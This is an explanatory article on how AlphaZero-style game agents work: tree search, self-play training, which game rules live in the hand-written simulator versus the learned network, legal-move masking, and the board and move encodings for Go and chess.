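# Whether AlphaZero-style game agents learn the rules and the board, or have them built in

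## How AlphaZero-style agents play and learn

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company, introduced it in December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it had beaten a champion program in each game after training only on games against itself. They described it as starting *tabula rasa* ("blank slate"), "given no domain knowledge except the game rules".

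A knight in chess moves two squares along a row or column and then one square to the side, and it may jump over other pieces. In AlphaZero, that rule could be in the neural network, whose contents come from training, in the search procedure that tries out continuations, or in ordinary code that DeepMind's programmers wrote. People use the name "AlphaZero" for all of these together, so a statement about what AlphaZero learned can be true of the network but false of the program as a whole. From here on, "agent" means the whole playing program and "network" means only the trained neural network.

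### The games

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. Capturing a single stone takes four enemy stones in the open and two in the corner. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives extra points (the komi) for moving second. Go also forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, because otherwise the players could capture and recapture the same stone forever.

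Most rules of chess depend only on the current board, but several depend on earlier moves. A player may castle, moving king and rook together, only if neither piece has moved. The game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, or when fifty moves go by without a capture or a pawn move. Tournament players have to claim these draws, but AlphaZero's designers made them automatic. A pawn may capture *en passant* only directly after an enemy pawn advances two squares. Two boards can therefore look identical but allow different moves. Shogi resembles chess, except that a player may drop captured pieces back onto the board as their own.

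### The network

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, which the network receives as a stack of number grids in a format the designers chose. The function f depends on a large set of numbers, the parameters θ, and training consists of adjusting them.

The output p, called the policy, lists a probability for each move. The output v, called the value, is a single number between −1 and 1. It estimates the expected result of the game for the player whose turn it is, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.2 could mean either 60 wins and 40 losses in a hundred games or 20 wins and 80 draws.

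The network computes p and v from a position in a single calculation, without looking ahead. Its parameters are random before training, so at first p and v carry no information about good play. After training, they replace the handwritten formulas that chess programs of the time used. Stockfish, the program that AlphaZero played in chess, scored positions in 2016 by adding up handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a carefully tuned weight.

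### How the agent chooses a move

AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. MCTS dates from 2006, as *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts, and it made Go programs much stronger well before neural networks did. Early versions judged a position by playing more or less random moves from it to the end of the game and noting who won. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead of these random games.

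The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a legal move leading to another position. For each move, the tree stores how many times the search has tried it (N), the average value of the positions that followed (Q), and the probability that the policy gave it (P). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how one pass through the tree, which they call a simulation, updates these numbers.

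A simulation begins with selection. From the root, the search follows the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

U = c_puct × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to that move accumulate. The policy therefore has most influence early on, and later the measured average Q takes over. The search repeats this choice at each position it reaches until it arrives at one that the tree has not yet explored.

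In the next step, expansion, the search gives the new position one branch for each legal move. The position and the list of legal moves come from the simulator, which is hand-written code that applies the rules.

To evaluate the new position, the search passes it to the network, which returns p and v. The search sets the probabilities of illegal moves in p to zero, then uses p for the P values of the new branches. If the new position ends the game, the search uses the actual result instead of v.

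In the last stage, backup, the search goes back along the path to the root. For each move, it adds one visit and includes the new value in that move's average. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the value changes sign at every step.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training, then chose its move according to the visit counts at the root. Visit counts are more reliable than Q, the move's average value, because a single bad estimate can give a high Q to a move that the search has tried only once. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

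AlphaZero's averaging of position evaluations departed from normal practice in chess. Engines like Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and carries one leaf's score up to the root. Silver and colleagues argue that this suits a neural network poorly, because the score that reaches the root may well contain the network's largest error. Errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions.

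### A worked example

Suppose White has three legal moves, c_puct is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations so far. All the numbers here are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.60 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pawn push | 0.30 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Queen capture | 0.10 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The policy gave the knight move twice the probability of the pawn push, and the knight move has had slightly more visits. But the positions after the pawn push have had a higher average value, and that move's total is now the highest, so the 17th simulation goes there. If the simulation ends in a new position that the network values at 0.70 for White, the pawn push then has 8 visits, and its average rises from 0.30 to (7 × 0.30 + 0.70) / 8 = 0.35.

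Suppose that after 800 simulations the knight move has 80 visits, the pawn push has 716 and the queen capture has 4. Dividing by 800 gives the probabilities 0.10, 0.895 and 0.005. These probabilities are π, the search's recommendation, and they differ a lot from the network's initial 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, here the pawn push. During training, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so it would play the knight move about one time in ten. It also adds random noise to the P values at the root during training, which gives even unpromising moves a chance of a visit.

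### Self-play and the training loss

The agent generates its training data through self-play, playing both sides of a game and searching before every move. For each position, the program stores the position s and the move probabilities π that the search produced. When the game ends, the simulator scores it, and the program adds the result z to each stored position. The value of z is 1 if the player to move in that position won, 0 if the game was drawn, and −1 if that player lost.

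Training then adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual and predicted results. If the network had valued White's position in the example at 0.10 and White went on to win, this term would be (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The cross-entropy, −π·log p, measures how far the network's policy is from the search probabilities. With the numbers above, it is about 1.14. It would fall to 0.36, its minimum for this π, if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly. Training on this position therefore raises the network's probability for the pawn push and its value for the position. The last term, c‖θ‖², is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

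A single win is weak evidence that a position was good, because the winner may have been behind at that point and the loser may have blundered later. The value estimate becomes accurate only over millions of games. The policy gets more information from each position, because π gives a probability for every possible move.

After each update, the improved network guides the next round of games. Silver and colleagues attribute the progress to the search, which usually recommends much stronger moves than the network's policy does alone. Training the network to imitate the search makes the network stronger, which in turn improves the search's moves. The results z tie the training to how games actually end. Without them, the network would be learning from a search that relies only on the network's own estimates.

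The same paper, which describes AlphaZero's direct predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, reports how much search adds to playing strength. It uses the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The full agent reached a rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, reached 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower. The network's rating still represents strong Go, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

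### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind arrived at this design in stages, beginning with AlphaGo, which it published in 2016. AlphaGo combined tree search with separate policy and value networks. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from expert human games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved it by self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Plaat writes that experts had expected a program of that strength to be at least ten years away.

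AlphaGo Zero (2017) stopped using human games, merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, and dropped random playouts. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

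Later the same year, AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the game in Go. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use the technique. DeepMind used one algorithm with nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each, using only positions from that game.

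To train AlphaZero, DeepMind generated games on 5,000 specialised chips called TPUs and updated the network's parameters 700,000 times, each time on a batch of 4,096 positions. In the 2017 preprint, the chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

The preprint also reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a much larger test in *Science*. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of a fixed minute for every move. Over 1,000 games of chess, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

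AlphaZero ran on four TPUs in these matches and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores. Each program had the kind of hardware it was built for, so the result compares complete systems rather than algorithms on equal machines. AlphaZero won despite examining only about 60,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when Silver and colleagues cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's.

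MuZero, which DeepMind described in a 2019 preprint, kept AlphaZero's tree search and self-play but looked ahead with a learned model of the game instead of the simulator AlphaZero relies on.

These programs are now historical, but their method is still in use, and *Minibal* (2026) calls it a "dominant template" for superhuman play in games where nothing is hidden from either player. It no longer leads in chess. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero, lost the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish with 21 wins, 43 draws and 36 losses, and it did not reach the 2026 final, according to the tables in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish has also replaced its handcrafted scoring with a neural network. For version 19, released in September 2026, its developers trained that network on hundreds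 of billions of positions that they had first scored with a Leela network.

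## Where the rules of the game are built in

DeepMind published lists of what it had built into these programs. In the "Domain Knowledge" section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that the program uses. They say these items "would need to be replaced" before it could learn a different game. The program has perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position. It scores its training games under the Tromp-Taylor version of the Go rules. The network takes its input as a 19-by-19 image, to match the board. The program also uses the rotations and reflections of the board, and the fact that swapping the colours changes nothing apart from the komi.

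AlphaZero's list of domain knowledge has five entries. Silver and colleagues kept the rules and the grid, and dropped the rotations and reflections. They added an entry stating that they had used the rules to design the encoding. The input has places for castling rights and repeated positions, and the output has places for promotions and shogi drops. The other two entries are a limit on game length and a setting for exploration noise. Both papers state that the program uses no domain knowledge beyond its list.

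*Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) sorts the knowledge that AlphaZero-style programs need into three kinds: a complete implementation of the rules, a choice of features to give the network, and a list of all the moves that could ever occur. The features and the list of moves belong to the encoding. The implementation of the rules is the simulator, which has three jobs during the search.

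### What the simulator does

The simulator's first function is to compute the position that follows a move. Most chess moves take one piece from one square to another, but castling moves two pieces, and an *en passant* capture removes a pawn from a square that the capturing pawn never enters. In Go, placing a single stone can remove a large group from the board. The simulator applies these rules exactly, so even after twenty simulated moves, the position is the one that would arise in a real game. AlphaZero's network doesn't have to predict how a move changes the board, whereas MuZero's does.

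It also lists the legal moves. In chess this takes more than knowing how each piece moves, because players may not leave their own king in check. A knight that shields its king from a rook, for example, has no legal moves. Since the search tree has branches only for legal moves, AlphaZero never plays an illegal one, even at the start of training when the network's parameters are random.

The simulator's third job is to detect the end of the game and score it. It recognises checkmate, stalemate and the various draws in chess, and two consecutive passes in Go. Every result z in the training data comes from the simulator, so it is the program's only source of information about what counts as winning. The same training procedure would produce an agent highly skilled at losing if a programmer reversed the sign of z.

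### One simulation, step by step

A common beginner's trap in chess shows what is built in and what is learned. White has advanced the king's pawn two squares and moved a bishop to c4 and the queen to h5. Black has also advanced the king's pawn two squares and has developed both knights, overlooking that White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7. White can now checkmate by taking that pawn with the queen. White can also give check by taking the pawn on e5 with the queen, but a knight can then capture the queen.

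Suppose the search has already added White's legal moves to the tree, and the next simulation follows the capture on e5. The value and probabilities here are invented.

| Step | What happens | What does it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Queen takes e5 has the highest Q + U | Search formula, using the network's P |
| Next position | The black pawn leaves e5, the queen arrives, and it is Black's turn | Simulator |
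| End of game | Black is in check but can reply, so the game goes on | Simulator |
| Legal moves | Black has four: knight takes queen, or a knight, bishop or queen to e7 | Simulator |
| Encoding | The position becomes a stack of number grids | Hand-written encoding code |
| Evaluation | The grids yield 4,672 move probabilities and a value of 0.90 for Black | Network |
| Masking | All but four of the probabilities become zero, and the four are rescaled | Search code, using the simulator's list |
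| Backup | White's average for the move takes in −0.90 | Search formula |

Suppose the network gave the four legal replies probabilities of 0.72, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and spread the remaining 0.20 over moves that are illegal in this position. The legal-move mask removes the 0.20 and divides the rest by 0.80, which gives 0.90, 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.0125. These become the P values of the new branches.

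A simulation that follows the capture on f7 is shorter because the simulator finds that Black is in check and has no legal move. It returns a loss for Black, and backup records a win for White. The network doesn't evaluate the position, a shortcut that the *Alphazero Primer* in Leela Chess Zero's documentation also describes. With 800 simulations and a few dozen legal moves, even a search with an untrained network would almost certainly try the capture and find the mate, so AlphaZero could win from this position before it had learned anything.

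### Adjustments for training

DeepMind also altered some rules so that every training game would end with a definite result. Human Go players usually stop when they agree which stones are doomed, and remove those stones without playing out the captures. Two players moving at random have no such agreement and may pass with half the borders open. Silver and colleagues point out that the human scoring rules don't give a well-defined answer in that case. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives every final position a score by treating all stones still on the board as alive and awarding an empty region to a player if it touches only that player's stones. AlphaGo Zero trained with this scoring but played its matches under Chinese rules.

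The length limit serves the same purpose. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. In AlphaZero's training, chess and shogi games that went beyond a limit based on typical game length counted as draws.

The exploration noise depends on how many legal moves a game usually offers. During training, a quarter of each move's probability at the root of AlphaGo Zero's search came from random noise and the rest from the policy. A parameter α controls how evenly the noise spreads over the moves, with small values concentrating it on a few. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the approximate number of legal moves in a typical position. That number isn't a rule of the game, but anyone with a simulator could estimate it by playing random games and counting the legal moves in each position.

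### Whether the network knows which moves are legal

The agent has the rules because they are built into the simulator. Watching the agent play can't show whether the network also represents them. If a network put 99% of its probability on illegal moves, the legal-move mask would discard those moves and rescale the rest, and the agent would still play legal chess.

Some information about legality does reach the network in training. The search visits only legal moves, so illegal moves always have a probability of zero in the target π. Leela's networks also learn from visit counts, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Whether training drives the network's own probabilities for illegal moves towards zero depends on whether the programmers compute the loss before or after applying the mask.

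The network gives each move in the encoding a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by the sum of the exponentials. If the sum covers every move in the encoding, illegal moves get a share of the probability. Soemers and colleagues write the formula with a sum over only the legal moves, which gives illegal moves zero probability whatever their logits are.

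Let m be the total probability on legal moves before masking, and let q be the probabilities after masking. For each legal move, p = m × q. Since the probabilities in π add up to 1,

−π·log p = −π·log q − log m

The left side is the policy loss before masking, and −π·log q is the loss after masking. The difference, −log m, is a penalty for putting probability on illegal moves. In the chess example m was 0.80, so the penalty is 0.22. At m = 0.99 it would be 0.01. Training on the unmasked loss therefore pushes m towards 1. If the mask is applied before the loss is computed, m drops out, and the policy loss has zero gradient with respect to the logits of illegal moves in that position.

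The AlphaZero preprint describes the mask and the loss separately, without specifying their order in training, and people who rebuilt the program have disagreed about it. In Hanan's 2018 Leela Chess Zero forum thread, *Learning to favor legal moves*, the developer Alexander Lyashuk explained that Leela trained illegal moves "as having zero probability", so the network gave them very low probabilities and would mostly avoid them even without the mask. Another participant, citing a conversation with someone at DeepMind, replied that the company's network shouldn't be considering illegal moves at all. Leela's practice may also have changed or varied between networks. lczerolens' *Move Prediction*, a guide to a tool for studying Leela networks, warns that most of them "are trained only on legal moves", so users should look for the best move only among the legal ones.

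Programmers had a practical reason to care about the order. In *File format training data?*, a thread that anomander started in 2018, the contributor Trevor G counted moves in about 200 Leela training games. With the board turned so that the player to move is always at the bottom, the move from h2 to h3 was legal in 8,818 positions, while the move from g8 to f6 was legal in six and the agent played it in three of them. An unmasked loss pushes the probability of the g8 move down in nearly every position, so the network might underrate the move when it is best. This was Trevor G's hypothesis, which Trevor G hadn't tested on the network.

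Reports conflict on whether masking invalid moves before computing the loss improves learning. Timeroot (2018), in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, objected that an open AlphaZero implementation for Othello and other games was teaching its network how often a move is legal along with how good it is. After Timeroot moved the mask ahead of the loss, the program seemed to learn "several times faster". The chess programmer trulses tried both methods and saw no discernible difference in strength. Trevor G experimented with Othello and Connect Four and found some evidence that penalizing invalid moves helps a network understand the board, but also some that it biases the network against certain moves. These are informal reports from hobbyists about different games and programs, and they don't establish which order is better.

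None of them gives a figure for the probability on illegal moves, either. The closest measurement is in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which tested a transformer, a different design from AlphaZero's network. The transformer began with roughly equal probabilities for all moves, then learned to move only its own side's pieces, and by the end of training it separated legal from illegal moves almost perfectly. This doesn't show how well AlphaZero's network learned to do the same.

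trulses was replying to a more basic objection from chrisw (2018), in *Policy training in Alpha Zero, LC0*. A true beginner, chrisw argued, would see pieces on squares and game results, and nothing about how the pieces move. AlphaZero's inputs respect this, but its training targets mark out the legal moves, and training carries that pattern back into the network's weights. Information about movement thus gets in by the "back door". trulses answered that the search already uses the legal moves, so their appearance in the targets breaks no rule. Both points seem right to some extent. DeepMind said that it had supplied the rules, and the targets contain nothing that didn't come from the rules and the search. But because of those targets, the network doesn't have to discover how a knight moves from wins and losses alone. In every training position, the search supplies examples of moves that the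 pieces can make.

### Rules without strategy

The simulator lists the legal moves without ranking them. It includes moves that give away a queen along with moves that win one, and it assigns no value to any piece. The strongest chess programs of the time had a lot of built-in guidance on how to play. Stockfish had an opening book of prepared moves, a table of perfect play for positions with six or fewer pieces and some with seven, and rules about which lines to search more deeply. Silver and colleagues list these techniques and state that AlphaZero uses none of them.

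Earlier programs that learned from experience had also received more help than AlphaZero. The network in Giraffe, a 2015 chess program, was given maps of the weakest piece attacking and defending each square. Although such maps can be worked out from the rules, and so might count as "only the rules" on a generous reading, working out which pieces attack which squares is part of what a player has to learn. AlphaZero's designers left this to the network.

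In Go, an eye is an empty point surrounded by one player's stones. A group with two separate eyes is safe from capture because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A player who fills one of their own group's two eyes can therefore lose the whole group. The move is legal but almost always a serious mistake. According to Silver and colleagues, all previous Go programs excluded it, but AlphaGo Zero allowed it and had to learn to avoid it from losses.

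The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go strategies also suggests that nobody had supplied them. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. Human players learn about ladders, long chases that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero grasped them only much later. During its chess training, AlphaZero found and frequently played the twelve most popular human openings.

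### Changing the rules

Because the rules are in separate code, programmers can replace them and run the same training again. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, did this for nine variants of chess, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They trained a new network from scratch for each variant, using the same settings and a million updates each time. At least five of the variants needed only small changes to the simulator.

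| Variant | New rule | What changes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No-castling | Neither player may castle | List of legal moves |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | List of legal moves, including more *en passant* captures |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | List of legal moves |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square, but not behind their starting row | List of legal moves, and pawn moves no longer reset the fifty-move count |
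| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins instead of drawing | Scoring |

The agent's strategy changed with the rules. In one game under a rule that limits pawns to single steps, Black put a knight on a5. In ordinary chess this looks careless, because White could move a pawn from b2 to b4 and attack two knights at once. Here the pawn couldn't reach b4 in one move, and the agent took advantage of that without anyone having pointed it out. The relative values of the pieces, which Tomašev and colleagues estimated from 10,000 fast games per variant, also differed, as did the advantage of moving first. With a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54.0% in Torpedo.

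Tomašev and colleagues couldn't measure the agents' strength directly, because most of these variants had no strong players to test them against. They relied partly on Kramnik's judgement, and reasoned that small rule changes should leave the agents about equally strong. The study is good evidence that the method adapts to new rules, but weaker evidence of how well it plays under each set.

Training an agent from scratch on each variant of a game makes no use of what the variants have in common. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher study whether an agent can apply what it learned from one variant to another when it receives only the new rules.

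### Reading the rules from a description

DeepMind's programmers wrote a simulator for each game. In general game playing, a field that Stanford University's logic group formalised in 2005, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play without further human help. The best-known such language is the Game Description Language (GDL). A GDL text for noughts and crosses might include the rule that a player may mark a blank cell on their turn. GDL has reserved words for what is legal, what is true in the next state, when the game is over and what each player scores, and these match the simulator's three jobs. It supplies very little else, and *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) explains that even the board and arithmetic have to be defined from scratch.

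Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, connected AlphaZero's learning method to GDL. They identified six assumptions in AlphaZero: the game is zero-sum, it is symmetric between players, it has two players, they take turns, it has a board for which someone has designed a network, and the program knows the rules. Their agent drops all but the last. It gives each player separate policy and value outputs to allow cooperation, more than two players and simultaneous moves. It also scales exploration noise to the number of legal moves in the current position, so nobody has to supply an average number for the game.

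Goldwaser and Thielscher's program avoids the need for a hand-designed input by converting the GDL text into a large circuit of true-or-false statements, with 1,000 to 5,000 nodes in the games they tested. Given a position and the players' moves, the circuit computes the next position and its legal moves. They fed the value of every node into the neural network, including nodes that compute which moves are legal, because this left their small networks less to compute. Their network therefore received directly the kind of information that chrisw objected to AlphaZero's network receiving indirectly, although nobody had written code for the particular game.

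They tested the agent against a tree search that judges positions by random playouts, a method most winners of the field's competitions have used since 2007. Each side had two seconds per move. At Breakthrough, a game of advancing pawns, on a 6-by-6 board, the agent was winning 49 or 50 games out of 50 after 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours. It did noticeably less well at Connect Four, even though they had tuned its settings on that game. Part of the difference comes from the opponent, which had time for far fewer playouts at Breakthrough because random games are long and each turn offers about 16 moves, compared with seven in Connect Four. The results show that the learning method works with rules from a text file, at a scale far below AlphaZero's.

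Later work has relaxed other limits. Partridge and Thielscher's *Hidden Information General Game Playing with Deep Learning and Search* extends the approach to games in which players can't see everything. *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)* (2023) adapts AlphaZero for short training times while extracting less knowledge from the rules. GDL descriptions of complex games are long and slow to process, and *Regular Games* (2025) describes the resulting "arms race" to design faster and more convenient languages.

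A more convenient language tends to have more built into it. GDL has no concept of a board, so Goldwaser and Thielscher's network received a flat list of values and couldn't use the image-style processing that suits a grid. Ludii, a system with more than 500 games, includes boards and pieces as basic terms in its language. Soemers and colleagues could therefore write one procedure that lays out any Ludii game as a stack of grids for an AlphaZero-style network. They note that the procedure doesn't need knowledge of each game but does need similar knowledge of Ludii. Plaat considers AlphaZero less general than these systems because its designers shaped the input and output layers by hand for each game.

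## How the board and the moves are encoded

A neural network's input and output each contain a fixed number of values, so someone has to decide what each value stands for before training starts. AlphaZero's designers arranged the input as a stack of planes, each a grid the size of the board. In chess, the plane for a player's knights has 64 entries, with a 1 for each square that holds one of those knights and a 0 for every other square.

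An encoding can contain more or less knowledge of the game. In Go, it could show only where the stones are, or also which of them are in danger. DeepMind's 2016 Go encoding included a lot of this extra information, and its 2017 encoding left out nearly all of it.

### AlphaGo's 48 planes

AlphaGo's policy network received 48 planes for each position. Most of them describe things a player would have to work out from the stones, although Silver (2016) calls the input "a simple representation of the board state". Klein (2022) goes through the planes in *Neural Networks for Chess*, and they break down as follows.

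| Feature | Planes | What the planes show |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | 3 | The player's stones, the opponent's stones, empty points |
| Constants | 2 | All ones, all zeros |
| Age | 8 | How many turns ago a player placed each stone |
| Liberties | 8 | How many liberties each stone's group has |
| Captures | 8 | How many enemy stones a move here would capture |
| Danger | 8 | How many of the player's own stones a move here would expose to capture |
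| Liberties after the move | 8 | How many liberties a stone placed here would have |
| Ladders | 2 | Whether a move here wins a ladder, or escapes from one |
| Legal moves | 1 | Whether a move here is legal and leaves the player's own eyes open |

Five of these features use one-hot encoding, with eight planes each. For liberties, the first plane has a 1 on every stone whose group has one liberty, the second on every stone whose group has two, and so on up to the eighth, which covers eight or more. A group of five stones with three liberties appears as five ones in the third plane. The network can therefore detect a group in danger from a single plane.

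Some of the features follow directly from the rules. A program can find out how many stones a move would capture just by playing the move and counting. The ladder planes take more work, since the program has to follow the chase to its end to see whether the stones get away. Course notes from the University of Alberta list both ladder features, along with "self-atari size", the Go term for the danger feature in the table. AlphaGo Zero had no ladder planes and was slow to learn ladders.

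The plane for legal moves also encodes information about good play. Klein says only that it shows which moves are legal, but Plaat's list of inputs includes whether a move fills one of the player's own eyes. Such a move is legal but a mistake, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid it.

Klein points out that the network could learn all these features itself, given enough training. Calculating them in advance let DeepMind use a smaller network and train it for less time.

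### Seventeen planes for AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's input has only 17 planes. Silver and colleagues write it as

s = [X₀, Y₀, X₁, Y₁, …, X₇, Y₇, C]

where X₀ marks the current player's stones and Y₀ the opponent's. X₁ and Y₁ mark the same players' stones one move earlier, and so on back to seven moves earlier. At the start of a game, the planes for moves that haven't happened yet contain only zeros. C is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is.

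The input includes earlier positions because of the rule against repetition. Suppose Black has just captured a single white stone, and White could immediately capture the stone that took it. If that would recreate the position before Black's capture, the move is illegal, but the current stones alone aren't enough to show this. A network that also receives the earlier position has enough information to detect the repetition. Eight positions don't cover every case, because a longer cycle could repeat a position from further back, which only the simulator would detect.

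The input includes the plane C because of komi, the extra points given to White. AlphaGo Zero played its matches with a komi of 7.5, so a player who is five points ahead on the board loses as Black and wins as White. The other planes distinguish only "current player" from "opponent", so without C the network couldn't tell these cases apart. The network isn't given the size of the komi, so it has to learn from game results how large a lead Black needs.

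None of the 17 planes marks liberties, captures or ladders. Together they contain about the minimum information needed to determine who is winning a game of Go.

### 119 planes for chess

Silver and colleagues needed 119 planes to encode chess, which has more kinds of pieces than Go and several rules that depend on the game's history.

| Feature | Planes | Positions covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
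| Current player's pieces, one plane per type | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Opponent's pieces, one plane per type | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Repetitions | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 | Current only | 1 |
| Total move count | 1 | Current only | 1 |
| Current player's castling rights | 2 | Current only | 2 |
| Opponent's castling rights | 2 | Current only | 2 |
| Moves without progress | 1 | Current only | 1 |

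The input has 8 × (6 + 6 + 2) + 7 = 119 planes. With 64 squares per plane, the network receives 7,616 numbers for each position. The total comes to 119 only if the two repetition planes are included for each of the eight positions, although the paper's text groups them with the constant planes in the lower half of the table.

Using one plane per type of piece builds in the fact that a player's two knights are the same type of piece. A newcomer shown 32 unlabelled objects would have to discover this. The planes don't encode what a knight does or what it is worth, and they represent the king in the same way as any other piece.

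Several of the remaining planes record facts about the game's past that the current board doesn't show. Suppose White is a rook ahead, but Black can draw the game by forcing the same position to occur for the third time. The earlier occurrences may lie outside the eight positions in the input, so the program counts them over the whole game, using the rules' definition of when two positions are the same, and enters the count in the repetition planes. The input doesn't include the effect of repetition, so the network has to learn from results that games with a high count often end in a draw.

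Castling rights also depend on earlier moves, so four planes record which rights remain, two for each player (kingside and queenside). A plane is all ones if the right exists and all zeros if it doesn't. The planes don't show which pieces move in castling or where they go.

The progress plane holds the same number on all 64 squares, the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's games end in a draw when the count reaches 50. If White can force checkmate in ten moves without a capture or pawn move, the position is a win when the count is 5 and a draw when it is 45. Programmers who didn't know the rule would have no reason to count these moves rather than, for example, moves since the last check.

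Klein can't see why AlphaZero needs the total move count and notes that Leela Chess Zero leaves it out. The count may be related to the length limit in training, since it would show how close a game was to that limit.

AlphaZero has no plane for *en passant* captures. A network can work out when one is possible by comparing the last two positions to see whether an enemy pawn has just advanced two squares from its starting square. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (Czech, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) starts from an AlphaZero-style encoding that does include a plane marking the square where such a capture is possible.

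### 4,672 possible moves

The number of legal moves varies between positions, but the network must always output the same number of values. This is easy in Go, where a move is either a stone on one of 361 points or a pass, so the policy has 362 entries.

Silver and colleagues describe a chess move by the square where the player picks up a piece and the way the piece moves from there. The output is a stack of 73 planes of 8 by 8 squares, where each plane represents a type of movement and each position within it represents a starting square.

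| Type of movement | How the planes are counted | Planes | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-type moves | 8 directions × 7 distances | 56 | 3,584 |
| Knight moves | 8 jumps | 8 | 512 |
| Underpromotions | 3 directions × 3 pieces | 9 | 576 |
| Total | | 73 | 4,672 |

The queen-type planes also encode the moves of rooks, bishops, kings and pawns, which ordinarily move in straight lines. A pawn that reaches the last row must become another piece, and players nearly always choose a queen. AlphaZero treats a queen-type pawn move to that row as promotion to a queen. The nine underpromotion planes cover promotion to a knight, bishop or rook when the pawn moves straight ahead or captures to either side. Castling has no plane of its own, so it is presumably encoded as the king moving two squares left or right.

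White's knight move from g1 to f3 has its entry in the bottom row, seventh column, because the knight starts on g1. The knight goes two squares up and one to the left. Klein lists the eight knight jumps clockwise, starting with two up and one right, so this jump comes last. If AlphaZero uses the same order, the move is the g1 entry in plane 64, the last knight plane. The pawn move from f2 to f3 ends on the same square but has a different entry, at f2 in the plane for one square straight ahead.

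White has 20 legal moves in the opening position. Each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares, and each of the two knights can move to two squares. These 20 moves make up 0.4% of the outputs. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly would put 99.6% of it on illegal moves, which the legal-move mask would remove.

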